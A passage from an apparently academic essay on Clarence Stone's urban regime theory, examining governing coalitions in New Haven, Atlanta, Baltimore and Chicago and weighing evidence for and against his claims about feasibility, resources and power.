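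Stone connects this to a distinction that James March, a political scientist who studied organizations, made in a 1966 essay. In a power-depleting model, people use up power by exercising it. A mayor who has to win over one resistant alderman after another uses up favors and time on each of them and has less left for anything else. In a power-generating model, people gain power by using it together. A finished project brings the partners money and makes them trust each other more, which helps them with the next project, while those who resisted miss out.

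New Haven had some of both. Federal approval of Oak Street came a week before the 1955 election, which Lee won by 20,000 votes, and he and his partners went on to the much more ambitious Church Street project. Protests and lawsuits by shopkeepers, and quarrels among larger owners over the best sites, delayed that project so long that the developer withdrew. The clearance went ahead, but the resisters made the program slower and more expensive, as they would in a depleting model. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* credits March himself with showing that treating all forms of power as one process leads to a dead end.

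### Wanting what can be done

Pluralists generally took people's preferences as given and asked whose preferences prevailed. Stone thinks preferences depend partly on what looks feasible. He assumes people respond mostly to what is familiar and concrete, but also like to be part of something larger than themselves. They would rather join a worthwhile cause that might succeed than one that seems hopeless. Their support makes the cause more feasible, which attracts more supporters. A leader must therefore convince people that a goal is achievable as well as good, which is much easier when a bank or a university supports it.

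This differs from Steven Lukes's idea that the powerful shape what others want. A mayor might still believe that schools matter more than department stores, but put his effort into the stores because he knew who could finance them and whom to call. Stone suggests that business may dominate city politics more because people find it easy to cooperate in making a profit than because its ideas go unchallenged.

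The history of Church Street offers some support for this. The first plan was entirely private and collapsed when some owners held out for high prices. Lee and Logue then considered smaller projects with federal subsidies. But when they approached the First New Haven National Bank, the largest in the city, its leaders said they would support the plan only if it became much bigger. It grew into the second-largest redevelopment project in the country. Domhoff concludes that the bank was giving the orders. But the story also fits the idea that officials' ambitions grow and shrink with the support available. Or Lee may have wanted a grand project from the beginning and adjusted only his plans. Showing that his preferences changed would require evidence of what he wanted when he expected no support.

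### Why clearance was easier than school reform

A selective incentive is a benefit that goes only to those who take part, which gives people a reason to help instead of leaving the work to others. A builder gets paid for a parking garage only if the city goes ahead with it and hires his firm. Redevelopment consists of many such projects, each with its own contracts, fees and jobs, and the benefits come fairly soon. Officials can divide these benefits up and offer some to potential opponents. In New Haven the program included new school buildings and housing for the elderly, which helped win support from people who had little interest in a new hotel.

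Redevelopment also needed the cooperation of only a few people at the top. Stone and Whelan describe how Lee set up the redevelopment agency to answer to him rather than to the board of aldermen. Because most of the agency's money came from federal and foundation grants, he could largely keep the aldermen out.

A superintendent might want every eight-year-old in the city to read well. Hundreds of teachers would have to change how they teach, and thousands of families would have to help, perhaps for years before anyone saw much difference. A family that did nothing would still benefit from better schools. The superintendent could give bonuses to some teachers or hire a few consultants, but most of the people whose help she needed would not get a contract or a fee. She would find it easier to put up a new school building, since that provides work for builders and architects.

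In New Haven, the people with the most resources also had little personal stake in the public schools. Dahl noted that most of the social elite and many of the economic elite who lived in the city sent their children to private schools. Many others lived in the suburbs. Domhoff points out that businesspeople dominated the city's Board of Finance, which controlled school spending, so they had a say in the cost of education, which did affect them. This suggests that the schools were neglected for the simpler reason that people with influence did not want to pay for them.

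Stone's own comparison with the suburbs partly supports this. Corporate managers there join parents' associations and help make education a top priority, and the schools have a strong tax base. School reform can therefore be organized, but it is hard where few of the people with money and organizational skill have children in the schools. Selective incentives explain only part of the difference.

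### Feasibility before the fact

Saying that New Haven chose redevelopment because it was feasible is circular if the only evidence of feasibility is that redevelopment happened. To avoid this, researchers have to judge feasibility by things they can observe beforehand, such as how many actors a plan requires, whether those actors control the necessary resources, who will pay, and what each participant will get.

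The program's timing shows that this is possible. A Yale planner proposed in 1943 that institutions should take over the Oak Street area, and a prominent architect made a more detailed proposal a year later. But money was short, and the 1949 federal housing law did not attract enough real estate interests until Congress revised it in 1954. The state's highest court also had to rule on whether urban renewal was constitutional, and state highway officials had to agree to pay for the connector. An observer could have listed these obstacles in 1953 and predicted that the project would go ahead once they were gone. Lee took office just as they were disappearing, which makes it hard to separate the explanations.

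The coalition also removed some obstacles itself. State engineers saw no traffic justification for the connector, but New Haven's leaders lobbied until the state agreed to build it at no cost to the city. Church Street did not really qualify as slum clearance, so Lee's team added four residential blocks to make it technically eligible, and Bush pressed the federal housing agency for approval. Ralph Taylor, one of the officials in charge, privately called the result "a perversion" of the program's purpose. When participants can bend the rules like this, a project's feasibility depends partly on their influence, so a fair test would have to measure feasibility and influence before the lobbying began.

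The early plans also raise a problem for the claim about preferences. The chamber wanted clearance long before it was practicable, and its wishes hardly changed when federal money arrived. Stone applies his claim particularly to public officials, and the evidence about them is more favorable but still mixed. Domhoff found that, in the local newspaper's coverage of the 1953 campaign, the Republican incumbent, William Celentano, talked more about renewal than Lee did. Lee made it his main cause only after taking office. But he had worked for the chamber before the war and had pressed for a city planning commission as an alderman, so his interest was not entirely new.

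### Could popularity explain it?

A pluralist might reply that the program went ahead because most voters liked it. Lee won by only about 3,500 votes in 1953, but voters then kept him in office until he retired. Majority support can explain why they did not stop the program the way Kalamazoo's voters stopped theirs. Stone accepts that a development regime, his name for a coalition like Lee's, has to avoid defeat at the polls.

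The pluralist account explains less about what the city did. People may vote for a mayor because they like his personality or his party, or just dislike his opponent, so we can't infer from Mayor Lee's victories how many voters wanted the Church Street project in particular. Even a large majority in favor of the project would not have produced a department store. Lee also failed to win approval for a new city charter that would have given him more authority. He was the same popular and skillful politician in both cases, but in redevelopment he had federal money and private partners. This favors the regime explanation, although one failed charter is weak evidence, and a pluralist could say that the charter had less latent support.

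Lee's skill was probably not the only reason New Haven received so much, since other places in Connecticut also did unusually well. Excluding New Haven, the state received $132 in renewal grants per resident, more than any other state except Alaska. Domhoff gives much of the credit to Bush, whose committee had influence over the federal agency. But Bush's influence cannot account for all of New Haven's $1,018 per resident, and Lee and Yale could both have helped secure the rest.

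Better evidence would come from cases in which voters and partners did not change together. If majority support drives policy, a mayor elected by different voters should usually pursue a different program, even with the same banks and university in town. Stone's theory implies that the program should change less than the electorate. New Haven is a small example, since the basic plans remained almost the same when Lee took over from Celentano, although Celentano had done best in Italian precincts and Lee in Irish ones. Another test would compare cities with similar support for renewal in polls, only some of which had an institution like Yale ready to buy the land. Regime theorists would expect the cities without such a buyer to accomplish less.

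Officials' private papers from before the money arrived would help test Stone's claim that feasibility shapes preferences, because they could show which ideas officials had considered and why they dropped them. Researchers could then look at what officials did when grants became available for something else. If officials who had ignored job training took it up once they had willing employers and federal funds, that would support Stone's claim. If they had the same opportunities for training as for clearance and still chose clearance, that would count against him and fit better with Domhoff's view that the First New Haven National Bank and Yale ruled the city while Lee and Logue merely governed it. But Domhoff also accepts that a skilled administration may in some cases be the necessary final ingredient, so his view is closer to Stone's than the distinction between ruling and governing suggests.

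In *Explaining urban regimes*, Dowding argues that regime theory was at its best in Stone's book on Atlanta because it addressed the specific puzzle of why politicians who depended on different groups of voters built similar governing coalitions. New Haven does not allow a similar comparison, because it had only one change of mayor at the crucial time and too much else changed with it.

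## Atlanta, 1946 to 1988: a business and Black political coalition that governed

Atlanta's electorate changed far more between 1946 and 1988 than New Haven's under Richard Lee. Black residents gained an effective vote in city elections only at the start of the period. By 1970 they were a majority of the population, and in 1973 they helped elect the city's first Black mayor, Maynard Jackson. But Jackson and his successor ended up working with the same downtown business leaders as the white mayors before them, on much the same rebuilding program. Stone wrote *Regime Politics* (1989) to explain how this arrangement formed and why it lasted.

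Atlanta also puzzled Stone because its government had only modest legal powers yet carried out two very controversial changes, he told Desage and Mercure-Jolette in *De quoi les villes sont-elles « capables » ?* (2020). It rebuilt a railroad city for the automobile, and it gave up legal segregation fairly peacefully. Stone attributed this to an informal coalition between the white business elite and the city's Black leaders, who had little ideological sympathy for each other.

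### How the alliance began

Georgia's Democrats had long allowed only white people to vote in their primaries. The Democratic nominee nearly always won the general election, so Black citizens had almost no influence even if they could vote in November. Federal courts ended the white primary in 1946. Black organizations then registered large numbers of voters, and Stone notes that public housing projects were key places for registration (*Now and Then*, 2015). Mayor William Hartsfield, who had first taken office in 1937, began to court these new voters.

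Mayor William Hartsfield also wanted more white voters. In 1952 the city annexed Buckhead, a rich white area to the north. *The Atlanta Way* (Edgett and Abdelaziz, 2021) describes the annexation as helping to preserve white political control and giving Buckhead's business leaders influence over the city's taxes. White politicians also supported new Black neighborhoods on the west side. Black leaders obtained this land for housing partly by agreeing that Black families would not settle in the north.

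Business and Black leaders could bargain because each group wanted several things and cared about some more than others. Business leaders' first priority was redeveloping land. They did not favor ending segregation, but Robert Woodruff, who ran Coca-Cola, worried about Atlanta's image in the rest of the world. Black leaders wanted land for a growing population, and they wanted the city to hire Black police officers. If segregation had been the only subject, the two groups would have had little to trade. The rural politicians who dominated Georgia saw segregation as a whole way of life and would not negotiate about it.

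Stone thinks the bargaining gradually changed what the partners wanted. They became proud of the city's peaceful reputation, which Hartsfield advertised with the slogan "the city too busy to hate", and came to value the alliance for its own sake. This is plausible, but the partners also kept benefiting from the alliance, so it is hard to tell how much of their loyalty came from pride.

Atlanta desegregated in negotiated steps. During the campaign to desegregate the buses, Black ministers worked closely with the mayor and asked Black riders not to sit beside white passengers, even after they had won the legal right to. In 1960 sit-ins spread to Atlanta from Greensboro, North Carolina, and caused tension between younger and older Black residents. The city was also less peaceful than its slogan suggested. Edgett and Abdelaziz note that white supremacists bombed a Black elementary school in 1960,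 after nineteen other racially motivated bombings in the city in thirteen years. Two years later Mayor Ivan Allen put up roadblocks to separate the white and Black parts of one neighborhood.

### Following a coalition for forty years

Floyd Hunter had studied Atlanta around 1950, mostly at a single point in time. Domhoff's *Atlanta* describes how Hunter used the reputational method. He collected the names of 175 leading people, then used the choices of fourteen well-informed residents to narrow the list to the forty most important. He interviewed 27 of the forty, along with 34 Black leaders and 14 planners and welfare workers. When he asked the top group to name the city's two main issues, 23 of the 26 who answered named a downtown association's plan for growth, while Black leaders named schools and housing.

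Interviews like these can show who the leaders are and what they care about. They are less useful for finding out why people with such different priorities would cooperate, or what would happen if some of them stopped. When Hunter returned in the early 1970s, he found that a group of Black and white leaders had replaced the private discussion clubs of his first study, but two studies twenty years apart could not show how that had happened.

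Stone used archives and interviews to follow the coalition from its formation through each major disturbance. He drew on the historical sociologist Philip Abrams's idea of "structuring", in which people's choices help create the conditions for their later choices. Following the coalition over time let him check whether the partners still cooperated after their original reasons for doing so had weakened.

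This method requires a rule for deciding whether a coalition is still the same one. Pierre (1991), in *Clarence N. Stone*, a review of the book, warns that if the governing coalition means everyone who controls political power, then anyone with influence belongs to it by definition. Stone held that Atlanta had a single regime "because the central membership of the coalition remained constant" and its basic way of promoting cooperation stayed the same, though he added that the Black partners' influence had grown enormously. Other researchers can check these claims, although they might disagree about who the central members were.

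Stone's findings support Hunter's view that downtown business was the strongest force in the city. But business had few votes of its own, and a list of the most powerful people cannot explain how business leaders kept the support of those who did have votes.

### What the partners exchanged

| Partner | Contributed | Received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downtown business leaders | Investment, credit, expertise, favorable publicity, influence with the governor | Cleared land, expressways, a stadium, and a reputation for racial peace that attracted investors |
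| Black middle-class leaders | Votes, and the organizing ability of churches, colleges and Black-owned businesses | Black police officers, land for housing, gradual desegregation, and later more city jobs and contracts |
| Mayors and city agencies | Legal authority, public money, mediation between the other partners | Electoral support, and allies who could help carry out large projects |

Both of the outside partners were well organized. Business leaders worked through the association Central Atlanta Progress, and firms expected their rising executives to take turns in civic posts. Black leaders knew that they would bargain badly if they were divided. But Stone describes the business elite as the senior partner. The partners also followed a rule against asking companies for anything that threatened their profits.

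Much of the coalition's influence over people came from the small opportunities it could offer, such as a city contract, a job in a public agency or a bank loan. Suppose a minister wants to build sixty apartments for elderly members of his church. He needs a construction loan and public land, and a friendly newspaper article would help. In Atlanta, he would probably have gone to people connected with downtown business for all of these. If those people also want an expressway through a neighborhood a mile away, he has a good reason to stay out of the fight, even if nobody threatens him. He gets his apartments, which benefit sixty households, and the expressway's opponents lose a speaker with a large congregation.

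Stone calls the resulting advantage preemptive power. A group has it when it already holds a position that makes others need its cooperation to get anything done. Opponents might stop the expressway, but the minister would still need a loan the following year and would have to go to the same people for it. To replace them, the opponents would have to prove that they could provide loans, jobs and finished projects themselves.

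In *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making* (1980), Stone had described a less deliberate advantage, which groups get from lasting features of society and the economy. A mayor may favor a bank over a tenants' association without being asked, because the bank's lending will matter to the mayor's later plans. The bank has this systemic power even if its directors take no part in politics. They gain preemptive power by organizing with other firms and becoming useful to nearly everyone who wants to start a project.

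### Seventeen thousand promised homes

Stone had already studied Atlanta's urban renewal for a 1976 book. One episode in the book, which Domhoff recounts in some detail, shows how people can win a concession and still not get what they wanted.

The renewal program started slowly. White residents protested against a tentative plan in 1950, and in 1954 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down the state law that allowed renewal. The legislature passed a new one in 1957. Over the next few years downtown leaders got almost everything they wanted. Their only setback came when a middle-income white neighborhood blocked the low-income housing sites they had agreed to in return for Black leaders' support.

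Meanwhile, the city kept clearing land. Expressways, urban renewal and downtown building forced about one in seven Atlantans to move between 1956 and 1966. A new sports stadium and the clearance around it displaced more than 900 Black families. In September 1966 a police officer shot a Black man named Harold Prather in Summerhill, a crowded neighborhood near the stadium. More than a thousand residents gathered, some of them throwing bricks and threatening to destroy the stadium. Police fired tear gas into the crowd, and over 300 officers guarded the stadium.

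In November, Mayor Allen announced a goal of 17,000 new homes for people with low and moderate incomes, of which 9,800 were due within two years. Officials also promised to improve neighborhoods and let residents participate in planning. A year earlier, they had justified renewal mainly as a way to promote economic growth, so anyone following public decisions would have concluded that the protesters had won.

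But the homes needed sites, money and organizations willing to build and run them. Business leaders had made clear that they wanted low-income housing outside the city, and real estate firms opposed any government role in building or managing it. Officials delayed and fought with neighborhood groups, which also began to argue among themselves. The pressure on city hall eased as the protests died down. The city ended up with only a few thousand of the 17,000 homes.

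Officials blamed neighborhoods for refusing the housing. Stone thought the lack of business support mattered even more. The stadium offers some evidence for his view, since the city built it despite neighborhood opposition. But a white middle-income neighborhood could resist much more effectively than the poor Black families who lived near the stadium. Separating the two explanations would require a housing project with strong business support and equally strong white opposition.

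The city kept a smaller promise much faster in 1967, after residents of Dixie Hills, another Black neighborhood, complained about poor sanitation and a lack of playgrounds. The morning after clashes with the police, workers began building several playgrounds, which the city could do with little outside help. The city also sent hundreds of police officers, whose gunfire killed one man and injured three others, and the protests ended soon afterward. Quick concessions like these can meet real needs, but they leave the main program unchanged.

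### A Black mayor and the same partners

Jackson's victory in 1973 gave him a chance to govern with different partners. According to Larry Keating, whose work Edgett and Abdelaziz summarize, he first tried to build a coalition of Black residents of several classes and liberal white residents. He encouraged neighborhoods to take part in planning and had an ally in the Citywide League of Neighborhoods. He also changed how the city hired and promoted people and negotiated contracts. *Afro-self-determinism and the Rise of The Black Mecca* describes these policies as a standard on which later Black administrations built.

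White business leaders became increasingly hostile. Jackson remained popular with voters, who comfortably reelected him in 1977, but he risked driving away investors the city needed. He gradually returned to the older alliance. Pierre reports that Jackson's election had led more to stalemate and friction than to better conditions for the poor Black residents who had supported him. Adapting a remark by the political scientist Stein Rokkan, Stone concluded that in Atlanta "voters count, but resources decide".

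Andrew Young, a former civil rights leader who became mayor in 1982, immediately repaired relations with business. "Politics doesn't control the world. Money does," he said. He described his role as making sure that white people got some of the power and Black people got some of the money. He won reelection in a landslide in 1985.

Atlanta therefore comes closer than New Haven to a test of whether voters or partners determine a city's program. The electorate changed far more than the main program did. This fits Stone's theory, but the electoral break was less complete than the change from white to Black mayors suggests. Many of the Black middle-class voters who supported Jackson had been part of the alliance for years, so one would expect some continuity even if voters determined the program. Peterson could also argue that any mayor would have had to satisfy investors.

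Jackson's contracting policy is harder for Peterson to explain because it survived business resistance. It could fit into the old arrangement because Black-owned firms could take a share of the work on projects that downtown leaders already wanted. But giving neighborhoods a lasting say over land would have threatened those projects.

### Why a rebuilt city stayed poor

By the 1980s the coalition had accomplished a good deal. Atlanta had expressways, a downtown stadium, a civic center and a rail transit system, MARTA, which business leaders had strongly supported. It also had a large Black middle class with much better access to public jobs. But only Newark had a higher poverty rate, according to the publisher's summary of *Regime Politics*, reproduced by Powell's.

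The poverty rate is an imperfect measure of how well the coalition governed. Many well-off white residents had moved to the suburbs, which would have raised the share of poor people in the city even if nobody became poorer. National changes in industry and federal spending also affected the rate. Better evidence comes from what the coalition did with its resources, including its failure to build the promised housing.

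Stone blamed this record on the coalition's composition. The problems that a city government takes seriously depend partly on who governs with it. Business was the best-organized private interest in Atlanta, and leaders settled much of the agenda out of public view. They could also quiet critics by offering them small opportunities. Organizations that might have spoken for poor residents had much less to offer, and the leaders could tell themselves that growth would eventually help everyone. Stone found that the benefits of growth had not reached the poor as promised.

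He rejected the idea that the city had to choose between efficiency and fairness. He compared social spending to repairing a house, where the owner pays now to avoid a larger bill later. On this view, Atlanta's leaders neglected the city's productive potential as well as the needs of its poor residents.

A program that former president Jimmy Carter started in the 1990s gives Stone's argument some support. Carter wanted the city to pay more attention to its struggling neighborhoods, but his program explicitly avoided expanding government and made only modest changes to how existing services reached people. Stone considers it largely ineffective because it added a goal without adding partners who could pursue it. This is only one program, and it might have failed for other reasons, such as poor management.

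The political scientist Richard Keiser disputes that poor Black residents gained little. *Black Political Incorporation under Neoliberalism* reports that he points to better services in working-class Black neighborhoods, minority businesses that hired more Black workers than comparable white firms, and a gradual reduction in police brutality. The essay accepts that these gains mattered but objects that he measures them against openly segregationist governments. He also leaves out the homes and jobs that people lost through redevelopment. Both sides may be right, since residents can be better off than under segregation but worse off than they would have been under a coalition that put housing first. Atlanta alone cannot show how well such a coalition would have worked.

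### Whether the theory makes race secondary

McGovern (2019), in *Analyzing Urban Politics*, reports growing criticism that political economy approaches, including regime theory, gave race a secondary role. The critics want to start with structural racism and ask how it shapes power in cities.

Atlanta gives them good evidence. A white neighborhood blocked the low-income housing sites, and this racial exclusion defeated part of a bargain that served business. White residents also left for suburbs where they could keep their neighborhoods and taxes separate. If we describe Black votes and bank loans simply as resources that the partners exchanged, we miss how unequal the exchange was. Black leaders had to use their political influence to get things that white residents took for granted, such as being able to live in most of the city.

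In Stone's defense, *Regime Politics* is largely about race, and he names a study of school desegregation among his influences. In *Who Is Governed?* (2009), however, he conceded that focusing on elites can underplay race, class and gender. Stone and Whelan argued the same year that race and capitalism are separate sources of inequality, though closely connected in practice. These concessions improve the theory, because it is hard to explain where Atlanta's housing went by looking only at investment and votes.

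The political scientist Adolph Reed warned against treating Black residents as one group with the same interests. Black professionals got many of the jobs and contracts, while poorer Black families were more likely to lose their homes. Race shaped the terms on which Black leaders joined the coalition, but class strongly affected which Black residents benefited from it.

### A regime that belonged to its period

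Stone later decided that he had described a temporary arrangement rather than a general way of governing cities. In *Now and Then*, he dates Atlanta's redevelopment period from about 1945 to 1980. The decline of the railroad city gave business leaders a reason to rebuild downtown just as Black residents were gaining political influence. Federal officials were also willing to pay for renewal and to press for civil rights. Young's years as mayor fall mostly outside this period, although Stone had earlier treated them as part of the same regime. He acknowledges that periods rarely divide cleanly.

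He lists several changes since then. The department store Rich's was once the force behind MARTA and much downtown development, but by 2015 Georgia State University was the main developer in the area. Corporate leaders had become less attached to the city and did little to stop its baseball team from planning a move to suburban Cobb County, which had always refused to join MARTA. Atlanta had also closed most of the public housing projects where Black organizations once registered voters.

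In *Reflections on Regime Politics From Governing Coalition to Urban Political Order*, Stone (2015) therefore proposed the broader concept of an urban political order, which includes all the relations among government, business and the rest of society, including people whom the governing coalition leaves out. He saw little reason to expect today's cities to have one stable coalition with a single main agenda. But he kept the principle that a city's resources must match its goals, which he described to Desage and Mercure-Jolette as almost an iron law.

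Jones-Correa and Wong (2015) argued in *Whose Politics?* that this revision still gave elites too much credit, and that neighborhood organizations, labor movements and immigrant groups can also sustain political work and offer cities other agendas. Stone partly agreed. He praised such groups in Los Angeles, Denver and elsewhere, but thought they were still too fragmented to build much momentum.

Recent writers disagree with Stone about how much has ended in Atlanta. Edgett and Abdelaziz trace the city's strategy from 1906 to the protests of 2020. After white mobs massacred Black residents in 1906, white leaders asked Black ministers and businessmen to help restore order. Edgett and Abdelaziz argue that the city still combines police repression with appeals by Black leaders who divide protesters. Their history is good evidence of a recurring way to contain protest, but this is not quite the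 same as Stone's regime, because Black leaders in 1906 could mediate but had few votes to bargain with.

The city's new police training center is a more recent example of cooperation between business and Black political elites. According to *Atlanta's Cop City*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the council approved the lease 10 to 4 in 2021 and $31 million in funding 11 to 4 in 2023, when the expected total cost was $90 million. *Cop City in Wakanda* (2026) notes that a city praised for its Black political leadership now faces criticism for an undemocratic development process. *Show Me Your Public Spaces* describes the collaboration between Black political and white economic elites as especially close since the 1996 Olympics, but adds that private equity has recently transformed the city.

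Black officials and white business leaders evidently still work together. But Stone considered a regime the same only if its central members and their way of cooperating stayed the same, and new investors and institutions make that doubtful. The Beltline, a 22-mile loop of trails on old railroad tracks, would be a better test than the training center because it will eventually connect 45 neighborhoods and needs cooperation for many years. The Roosevelt Institute's *Examining the Urban Revitalization to Gentrification Pipeline* calls it a major symbol of gentrification in the city. If the same organizations have financed it, kept it going through changes of mayor and decided how much affordable housing to build along it, Atlanta may have a new governing coalition, even if few of its members belonged to the old one.

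## Baltimore and Chicago: what more ambitious agendas require

Atlanta's coalition rebuilt the downtown but delivered little of the housing it had promised. In his 1993 article on the capacity to govern, Stone tried to explain in general terms why some programs are so much harder than others. He divided urban regimes into four types by their goals and described what each agenda requires of officials, private institutions and the public.

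### Four agendas and what they demand

A maintenance regime provides routine services, usually keeps taxes low and does not try to change much. A development regime, such as Lee's in New Haven, changes land use to attract growth or slow decline. A middle-class progressive regime pursues goals such as environmental protection, historic preservation and affordable housing, often by making developers contribute. A regime of lower-class opportunity expansion would offer poor residents better education, job training and transportation, and more chances to own a home or a business.

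| Regime | Main task | Participants | Resources | Public involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | Deliver routine services | Mainly city officials | Little beyond the city's ordinary means | Occasional approval at elections |
| Development | Coordinate a few large institutions | Officials, investors and developers | Legal authority, private investment, expertise, business connections and public subsidies | Voters need only refrain from defeating the officials |
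| Middle-class progressive | Regulate developers without driving them away | The same institutions, plus citizen groups | All of the above, plus organizations that can inform and mobilize citizens | Attentive voters, citizen boards and sometimes referendums |
| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Open up jobs, training and ownership on a large scale, and help people use them | The same, plus employers, schools and organizations of poor residents | All of the above, plus a capacity for mass involvement and probably outside money | Mass participation over many years |

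Stone thinks maintenance has become less common because, although it requires little of anyone, it also brings few rewards. A mayor who only keeps the streets clean gives up the chance to build a reputation, and residents may have to accept a slow decline.

Progressive officials have to restrict developers while keeping them building, as officials in Santa Monica did. Voters must care enough to support the rules, as they did in San Francisco's referendums, and know enough to accept compromises. Investment doesn't always have to come from businesses. Stone notes that labor unions helped finance New York's progressive housing policy.

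The last type faces an extra difficulty because institutions have to offer opportunities and people also have to use them. Suppose a hospital reserves 200 jobs for teenagers who finish a training course. Those whose older relatives took similar courses and found no work may not bother to enroll, so only 40 finish. The hospital decides that the program has failed and ends it, which confirms what the teenagers expected. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep the jobs open until the first graduates could persuade others that the jobs were real. Somebody would have to pay for half-empty classes in the meantime.

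The typology rests on Stone's rule that a coalition's resources must match its agenda. He graphed the resources required against the difficulty of the task, but gave no units for either. A mayor could use the graph to rank agendas, but not to tell whether $20 million and the support of forty churches would be enough for one of them. The rule does imply a rough prediction that a coalition that takes on a harder agenda without finding new resources should lose partners or fall back on something easier.

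Earlier typologies were more historical. Susan and Norman Fainstein distinguished three types of regime. Directive regimes cleared land in the 1950s and early 1960s with little effective opposition. Concessionary regimes made concessions to protesters after about 1965, and from the mid-1970s conserving regimes tried to protect city finances. Elkin's types were pluralist, federalist and entrepreneurial. National programs strengthened neighborhood and minority groups in his federalist regimes, while business faced unusually few constraints in entrepreneurial cities like Dallas.

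These typologies help explain why many cities changed at about the same time. Stone's is more useful for asking what a city would need in order to do something new. He meant to classify only American cities, and he considered the first three of his four types well documented there. He called the fourth "largely hypothetical", though he saw hints of it in Baltimore and Chicago.

### Baltimore's churches organize

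Baltimore lost about 40,000 manufacturing jobs between 1970 and 1985, while Mayor William Donald Schaefer concentrated on bringing tourists and investors to the Inner Harbor. Baltimoreans United in Leadership Development, or BUILD, began in 1977, when Black and white clergy recruited ten churches that agreed to pay dues. Deslippe (2020), in *BUILD, Baltimore's Working Poor, and Economic Citizenship in the 1990s*, reports that by the late 1980s BUILD had 47 congregations and three unions of teachers and principals, whose members included about 55,000 families.

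BUILD's member congregations each paid it up to $3,000 a year, so it did not depend on city hall for its budget. It hired a few organizers from the Industrial Areas Foundation, a national network that trained church members to run campaigns themselves. These members had about $13 million in local banks, a small sum for the banks, and wanted the banks to issue more mortgages in poor neighborhoods. When talks failed, the members lined up at the counters to change dollars into pennies and back. The banks gave in, and more than 500 residents got mortgages.

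BUILD did not endorse politicians. Before the 1987 election it drew up a program for the city, called it its candidate for mayor and signed up 75,000 residents, according to BUILD's own history. Business leaders were also worried about the schools by then. Orr describes in *Mayoral Leadership and Interest Group Politics* how their association, the Greater Baltimore Committee, formed a partnership with BUILD that year. BUILD obtained job guarantees for high school graduates and $15 million from companies for scholarships and college preparation. Stone thought such commitments could make opportunities real, although the schools themselves proved much harder to reform.

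BUILD also built affordable houses. It raised $2.25 million from congregations and religious bodies, then obtained $14.7 million from the city, state and federal governments, or about $6.50 for every dollar it had raised. The houses cost 40 percent less than the market price. BUILD built 1,000 of them according to Deslippe, or 767 according to its own history. Either figure is impressive for a group of churches, but by the mid-1990s, in almost half of Baltimore's neighborhoods, more than a fifth of residents were poor.

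### From a living wage to a social compact

In the early 1990s BUILD's pastors noticed that many people who came to their soup kitchens had jobs. Some worked for companies that cleaned schools or public buildings under contract with the city. BUILD joined forces with AFSCME, a public employees' union that was losing members to such contractors and was willing to pay most of the cost of organizing their workers. Kurt Schmoke, who had become mayor in 1987 with BUILD's tacit support, said he had no authority to raise the contract workers' wages. Mary Pat Clarke, his main opponent on the city council, got a legal opinion that he did. In December 1994 Baltimore passed the country's first living wage ordinance.

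The law initially required $6.10 an hour, up from the $4.25 that most of these workers had earned. For someone working 40 hours a week all year, that came to about $12,700, still below the federal poverty level of $14,000 for a family of four. Clarke's bill would have raised the wage to $7.70 within four years, or about $16,000 a year, but Schmoke insisted that later increases depend on the city's finances.

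The ordinance covered about 4,000 workers. A 1996 study of 31 contractors reported no layoffs, and the city took some school cleaning jobs back from private firms. The study came too early to show whether contractors would hire fewer people in later years. Over 125 cities and counties passed similar laws between 1994 and 2010.

This law needed only a council majority and the mayor's signature because it applied to the city's own contracts. BUILD's larger plan, the social compact, needed the cooperation of private employers. BUILD argued that hotels and other downtown businesses benefiting from public subsidies should pay a living wage, provide benefits and let their workers unionize. Schmoke told BUILD's members, "You guys are revolutionaries; I have to be the Mayor of Baltimore." Employers warned that investors would leave. One bank refused outright, and hotel managers rejected a room tax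 of a dollar a night that would have paid for the raises. The few employers who agreed included a small bus company and a hotel that was waiting for a city loan guarantee.

The service workers' own organization was also weak. It never had more than 500 members who paid dues regularly, and it lost some of them when it succeeded in getting the city to take their jobs back. Its worker-owned temporary employment agency was billing over $1 million a year by 2000, but closed after tourism fell sharply following the attacks of September 11, 2001. The organization folded in 2004.

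BUILD survived and kept winning public money for particular purposes. County Health Rankings' *BUILD Organizes to Renovate Baltimore Schools* (2014) reports that BUILD helped persuade the state in 2013 to approve a $1.1 billion plan for school buildings. But the compact had stalled by the end of the 1990s, and none of BUILD's campaigns in the following decade was as ambitious as the compact.

### Jobs instead of real estate in Chicago

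Unlike BUILD, Harold Washington controlled the mayor's office, having become Chicago's first Black mayor in 1983. Metropolitics' *Race and Progressive Politics in Chicago* describes how a coalition of minority groups, liberal reformers and neighborhood leaders registered large numbers of voters, though few voters crossed racial lines. His opponents on the city council blocked much of his program for at least two years. The Encyclopedia of Chicago notes that this stalemate, together with budget deficits, led Standard & Poor's to lower the city's bond rating.

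Chicago's factories employed 668,000 people in 1947 but 277,000 in 1982. Earlier mayors had concentrated on downtown offices and convention facilities, while Mayor Harold Washington's advisers wanted "jobs, not real estate". One adviser, the city planning professor Robert Mier, became commissioner of economic development and tried to help small factories survive in the neighborhoods.

Many of the partners for this program already existed. Chicago had hundreds of community organizations with experienced leaders, and Christopher Reed reports in *'Bedrock democracy'* (1989) that Washington announced that over 600 of them had helped plan the city budget. The number of local groups that the city paid to assist businesses rose from about 35 to over 100, and their funding rose from $400,000 to more than $3 million. Washington could also redirect city spending by executive order. Minority-owned firms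 had received roughly 10 percent of the city's $450 million in yearly purchases, and by 1987 they received 33 percent.

Housing required outside money. In 1984 Chicago brought banks, other companies and nonprofit developers into a partnership that had produced 1,800 affordable homes by 1989. The city had been losing about 6,000 homes a year for two decades, so these homes replaced less than four months of losses. Washington gave a much higher total of 18,000 homes by April 1986, but he counted every home built or repaired, and some of the repaired ones might have survived anyway.

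The decline of Chicago's steel industry showed how limited a mayor's capacity was. Five large mills in southeast Chicago had closed or were in danger of closing. Most of the big steel companies operated internationally and did not see their problems as local. Inland Steel, the only one still headquartered in Chicago, never formally joined Mayor Washington's task force on the industry. Ann Markusen, the task force's research director, found that steelmaking there still had a future. Her findings suggested that public financing might keep at least one mill open, but the task force did not recommend it. A city official later said the lack of a national policy was the obstacle they could not overcome.

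The neighborhoods also had trouble acting together. In 1984 a mostly white coalition of neighborhood groups proposed using downtown investment to pay for neighborhood projects. The proposal suited Washington's program, but the coalition and the administration struggled to agree on a version of it. On the West Side, one community organization supported a new football stadium because it might revive the area, while a group of clergy fought it because they expected poor residents to lose their homes. By 1989 the clergy were considering their own development plans but had trouble finding funding.

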